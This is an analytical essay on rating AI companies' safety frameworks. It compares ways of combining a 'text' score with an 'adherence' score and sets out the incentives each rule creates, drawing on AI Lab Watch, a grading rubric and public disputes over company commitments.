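Stein-Perlman welcomed Hendrycks' criticism but disputed some of the facts. Hendrycks thought that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI and Anthropic did, and that the scorecard's security scores seemed backward. Stein-Perlman had the same impression of Google but had found no objective criterion, based on public information, that would capture it. Hendrycks mentioned that Google's staff log in with physical keys, but was unsure what a good checklist would contain.

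Even Hendrycks wanted the scorecard to give credit for one promise. In July 2023, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and Hendrycks took this to be for its Superalignment team. Stein-Perlman answered that the pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years, so it might amount to very little by 2027. As evidence of practice, Hendrycks then said he had heard OpenAI employees outside the team complain that it had too much computing power. OpenAI later wrote that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the whole company. A rater would have had to settle what OpenAI had promised, and then would have needed inside information to find out whether it kept the promise.

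### A rubric with a category for adherence

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* treats adherence as a separate category. Graders mark a framework from A to F on seven criteria, using 21 indicators as a guide.

| Category | Criterion | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Reasoning, evidence and expert opinion that the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it |
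| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Commitments that the company has the technology, skills and money to carry out |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear responsibilities, incentives for staff, monitoring and separate oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Enough resources for the staff involved, and protection from interference by, for example, the product team |
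| Assurance | Transparency | Clear and complete commitments, with the reasons for them |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Outside experts who review the framework, and auditors who check how the company implements it |

Nine of the 21 indicators come under adherence, but they mostly help a grader judge whether a company is likely to comply, not whether it has complied. A company could have a responsible executive, bonuses for staff who follow the policy, regular drills and a well-funded safety team, and still have skipped a test the policy required. Past conduct plays a small part. For example, a company's track record counts as evidence of its competence, and graders give credit under external scrutiny for having audits of implementation.

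The rubric suggests three ways to collect grades. Outside experts could fill in a survey, or take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then grade again. The third way is an audit, in which graders see confidential information and can interview staff. The rubric describes audits as particularly useful for all three adherence criteria, as well as for credibility. Experts who filled in a survey without inside access would have to judge a company's incentives and monitoring largely from its own description of them, so their adherence grade would again be a grade for what the company wrote.

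Judging whether a company is likely to comply is still useful when a promise does not apply yet. For sixteen months, OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold did not apply to any model. Nobody could have graded whether OpenAI kept it during that time, but a grader with access could have asked whether the people responsible had the authority and resources to stop a training run.

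*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* advises against a single overall grade, because top marks elsewhere would not make up for an F on both credibility and robustness. It also recognises that readers may average the grades in their heads anyway, so a footnote offers a possible formula:

(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

When a rater multiplies the categories, a very low score in one of them pulls down the total, however good the others are. But the weights in this formula have no effect on how companies compare. They multiply every company's score by the same number, so the ranking and the ratios between scores stay the same. To make one category count for more, a rater would have to use exponents:

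Effectivenessᵃ × Adherenceᵇ × Assuranceᶜ

If *b* is 1, halving a company's adherence score halves its total. If *b* is 2, it cuts the total to a quarter.

### Five ways to combine two scores

The formula for combining separate scores into one, called the aggregation rule, can completely change a ranking. Suppose a rater has a list of 100 recommended practices, all equally important. A company's text score is the percentage of them that it promises to follow, and its adherence score is the percentage of its promises that it keeps. Company P promises a lot but keeps few of its promises, Q promises little but keeps nearly all of them, and R is in between on both scores.

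| Rule | P (text 90, adherence 20) | Q (text 30, adherence 90) | R (text 60, adherence 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Equal average | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Average with 75% weight on adherence | 37.5 | 75 | 60 |
| Lower of the two scores | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Text × adherence ÷ 100 | 18 | 27 | 36 |

If only text counts, P wins easily. If text and adherence count equally, P is only five points behind the others despite breaking four promises in five. It could catch up by promising the last ten practices on the list, even if it still kept only a fifth of its promises. Since following a framework usually takes more resources than writing one, P would probably add those promises before trying to keep more of them.

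When adherence counts for 75 percent of the rating, Q ranks first because it reliably follows its framework. But Q carries out only 27 of the practices under its framework, while R carries out 36. A customer who wants a company that keeps its word might prefer Q, but one who wants as many safeguards as possible would prefer R.

If the lower score counts, a company can raise its grade only by improving whichever of text and adherence scored lower. P can't raise its grade by making more promises, nor can Q by keeping its existing promises more faithfully. The drawback is that the rater ignores the higher score, so a company with 20 for both text and adherence would get the same grade as P.

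P promises 90 practices and keeps 20 percent of those promises, so multiplying the two gives 18, the number of practices it both promises and carries out. Adding a promise that it doesn't keep leaves this score unchanged, because the text score rises and the adherence score falls by just enough to offset the gain. Q could easily improve its score by writing down any good practices it already follows.

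That makes multiplication the best of the five rules if the rater has reliable information about adherence. It is still far from perfect, because some practices matter much more than others and P loses nothing for breaking 72 promises it could have left out. People who think a broken promise is worse than no promise would want adherence to count for more.

### When nobody knows whether a company complied

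Raters rarely have an adherence score to put into these formulas. A company with 90 for text and unknown adherence could score anywhere from 45 to 95 on the equal average, and from 0 to 90 if the rater multiplies the two scores.

One option is to score unknown adherence as zero, as Wang and colleagues did with practices that companies had not disclosed. The company then gets 45 on the equal average, ten points less than P, which is known to break most of its promises. The company therefore ranks below P even if it keeps its own promises.

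The case for counting unknown adherence as zero is that it gives every company a reason to provide evidence. Suppose the rater instead assumes that a company without evidence keeps 30 percent of its promises. Companies that keep more than that gain by proving it, so those that stay silent will mostly be the ones that keep less, which makes 30 percent too generous. If the rater lowers the figure, more companies gain by providing evidence, and the same reasoning applies again until the figure is close to zero.

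Giving a company zero for adherence it hasn't proved is fair only if it can prove it easily and safely. A company can easily publish a report that it promised to publish, so a zero is fair if the report is missing. It is much harder for a company to prove that its model weights are safe without giving thieves useful information. AI Lab Watch's later scorecard included a category for whether companies were preparing to protect their weights and code from the world's most capable hackers. Stein-Perlman gave two companies 3 and 5 percent and the other five zero. The standard was extremely demanding, and perhaps no company came close to meeting it, but these scores are of little use for comparing the companies' security.

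The rater could also publish the whole range. This is the most honest option, and it shows readers that the company could be better or worse than P, Q or R. But a range of 45 to 95 is too wide to be much use, and people might quote the midpoint of 70, which is higher than all three companies' scores even though nobody has checked whether the company kept any of its promises.

Ranges become more useful with partial evidence. If a reviewer checks half of the company's promises and finds that it kept 80 percent of those, its overall adherence is between 40 and 90 percent. Its equal average is then between 65 and 90, which puts it ahead of P, Q and R.

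If a rater counts promises that have not come due as kept, a company can improve its record by promising to act in situations it never expects to face. It would be better to leave these promises out and publish the count, for example that 12 of a company's 20 promises came due and it kept 11. The rubric's questions about feasibility and resources could cover the eight that have not come due.

### Fewer promises, fewer confessions

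A company can raise its adherence score by keeping more promises or by making fewer. P promises 90 practices and carries out 18 of them. If it deleted the 72 promises it breaks, its text score would drop to 18 and its adherence score would rise to 100, although its practices would not change.

| Rule | P before | P after deleting its broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90 | 18 |
| Equal average | 55 | 59 |
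| Average with 75% weight on adherence | 37.5 | 79.5 |
| Lower of the two scores | 20 | 18 |
| Text × adherence ÷ 100 | 18 | 18 |

With 75 percent of the weight on adherence, P goes from last place to first. If the rating is the lower of the text and adherence scores, P loses a little by deleting all 72 promises, but it could more than double its score, to 42, by deleting only 48. Of the four rules that count adherence, multiplication is the only one under which P cannot gain by deleting broken promises. If the rater gives adherence a higher exponent than text, P can gain under multiplication too.

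Companies sometimes narrow a promise shortly before they have to keep it. Anthropic weakened its commitments on insider threats days before releasing its Claude 4 models. According to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the company no longer had to be able to stop model weights from being stolen by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic considered the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, and objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that a company can meet its own requirements.

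A rater who compared Anthropic's conduct only with the policy in force on launch day would have missed this. Raters could instead grade a company against the strictest version of its framework from the six months before a release. Companies would object, with some justification, that they sometimes need to correct a promise that turned out to be impossible or pointless. The rater could make an exception if the company announced the change well in advance and explained it.

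Weighting adherence could also discourage companies from admitting lapses. If a company expects to lose *s* points for reporting a breach itself and *d* points if somebody else exposes it, and the chance of exposure is *p*, it does better by reporting the breach only when

*s* < *p* × *d*.

Suppose a company would lose 30 points if someone else exposed a breach, and the chance of that is one in ten. The company then does better to report the breach only if the penalty for a self-reported breach is below three points, so halving the usual penalty would not be nearly enough. But with a penalty that small, a company could break a promise whenever it liked and then confess. Outside reviews would help by raising the chance of exposure. If reviewers caught half of all breaches, the penalty for a self-reported breach could be almost 15 points and the company would still do better to report it.

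A rater could also give points for a breach report that explains what happened and what the company has changed, and take away more points if the same breach happens again. This might not outweigh the legal risk of reporting, since California's attorney general has already used OpenAI's own disclosures in a lawsuit against the company.

### Companies that promised nothing

A company with no framework, such as DeepSeek or Mistral, has no commitments to break. If a rater counted that as perfect adherence, the company would score 50 on the equal average. With 75 percent of the weight on adherence, it would score 75, tying with Q and beating R by 15 points. It would score zero if the rater multiplied the two scores or took the lower one, which is another advantage of those two rules.

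A minimum standard of ambition would address the problem more directly. The rater would grade adherence only if a framework had certain essential parts, such as testable thresholds for the main risks and conditions for halting development. Otherwise, the company would get "no adequate framework" instead of an adherence grade.

The minimum is hard to set. If a framework had to score at least 50 percent on SaferAI's scale, no company would qualify, because the highest score is 34 percent. Requiring frameworks to include conditions for halting development would be more realistic, since eight of the twelve in METR's comparison had them. Some careful companies with thin frameworks would fail at first, but many could pass by writing down what they already do.

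A company above the minimum could still pad its framework with easy promises. If it keeps nine trivial promises but breaks its promise to pause a dangerous training run, it has kept 90 percent of its promises. If the promise to pause counts for half the total, the company's adherence is 50 percent. Stein-Perlman (2025) used weights of this kind on AI Lab Watch, based on how much each criterion mattered for safety and revealed about a company, and acknowledged that they were "largely judgment calls".

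Companies may also make bolder plans if a delay doesn't count as a broken promise. In a post on commitments, AI Lab Watch recommended that companies distinguish their plans from their binding commitments and show, where relevant, that they are doing what they announce. It also recommended conditional commitments for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. A company could promise to adopt such a measure if it were assured that every other leading developer would too, and explain what would count as assurance.

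A rater could then grade plans for ambition and commitments for adherence. Companies would be tempted to move everything difficult into their plans, so the rater would need to check that the remaining commitments still met the minimum standard. A commitment that applies only if all of a company's competitors act first may never take effect.

### One grade or two

The simplest remedy is to publish separate grades for text and adherence. Readers could see that P scores 90 for text and 20 for adherence, and decide for themselves how much each matters. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) already graded its six domains separately, so a separate grade for adherence would fit its format.

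The main argument for a single grade is that more people will notice it, and a rating can't put pressure on companies if nobody notices it. When a reader asked for a simpler version of AI Lab Watch that people could easily share, Stein-Perlman agreed that simplicity would help, but thought a rating designed to attract attention would also need recognised experts and the backing of a credible organisation.

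Stein-Perlman had doubts about scores even on a specialist site. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the replacement for the original scorecard, Stein-Perlman admits to not feeling "great about the numbers" and describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, the reply was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

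Two grades are still simple enough for a headline. Most companies today would get something like "C for its framework, unverified for following it", and a company could remove "unverified" only by letting someone check. If a rater has to publish one number, multiplying the two grades is the best choice when someone has checked adherence. If nobody has, the rater should publish the framework grade and label it as a grade for the text alone.
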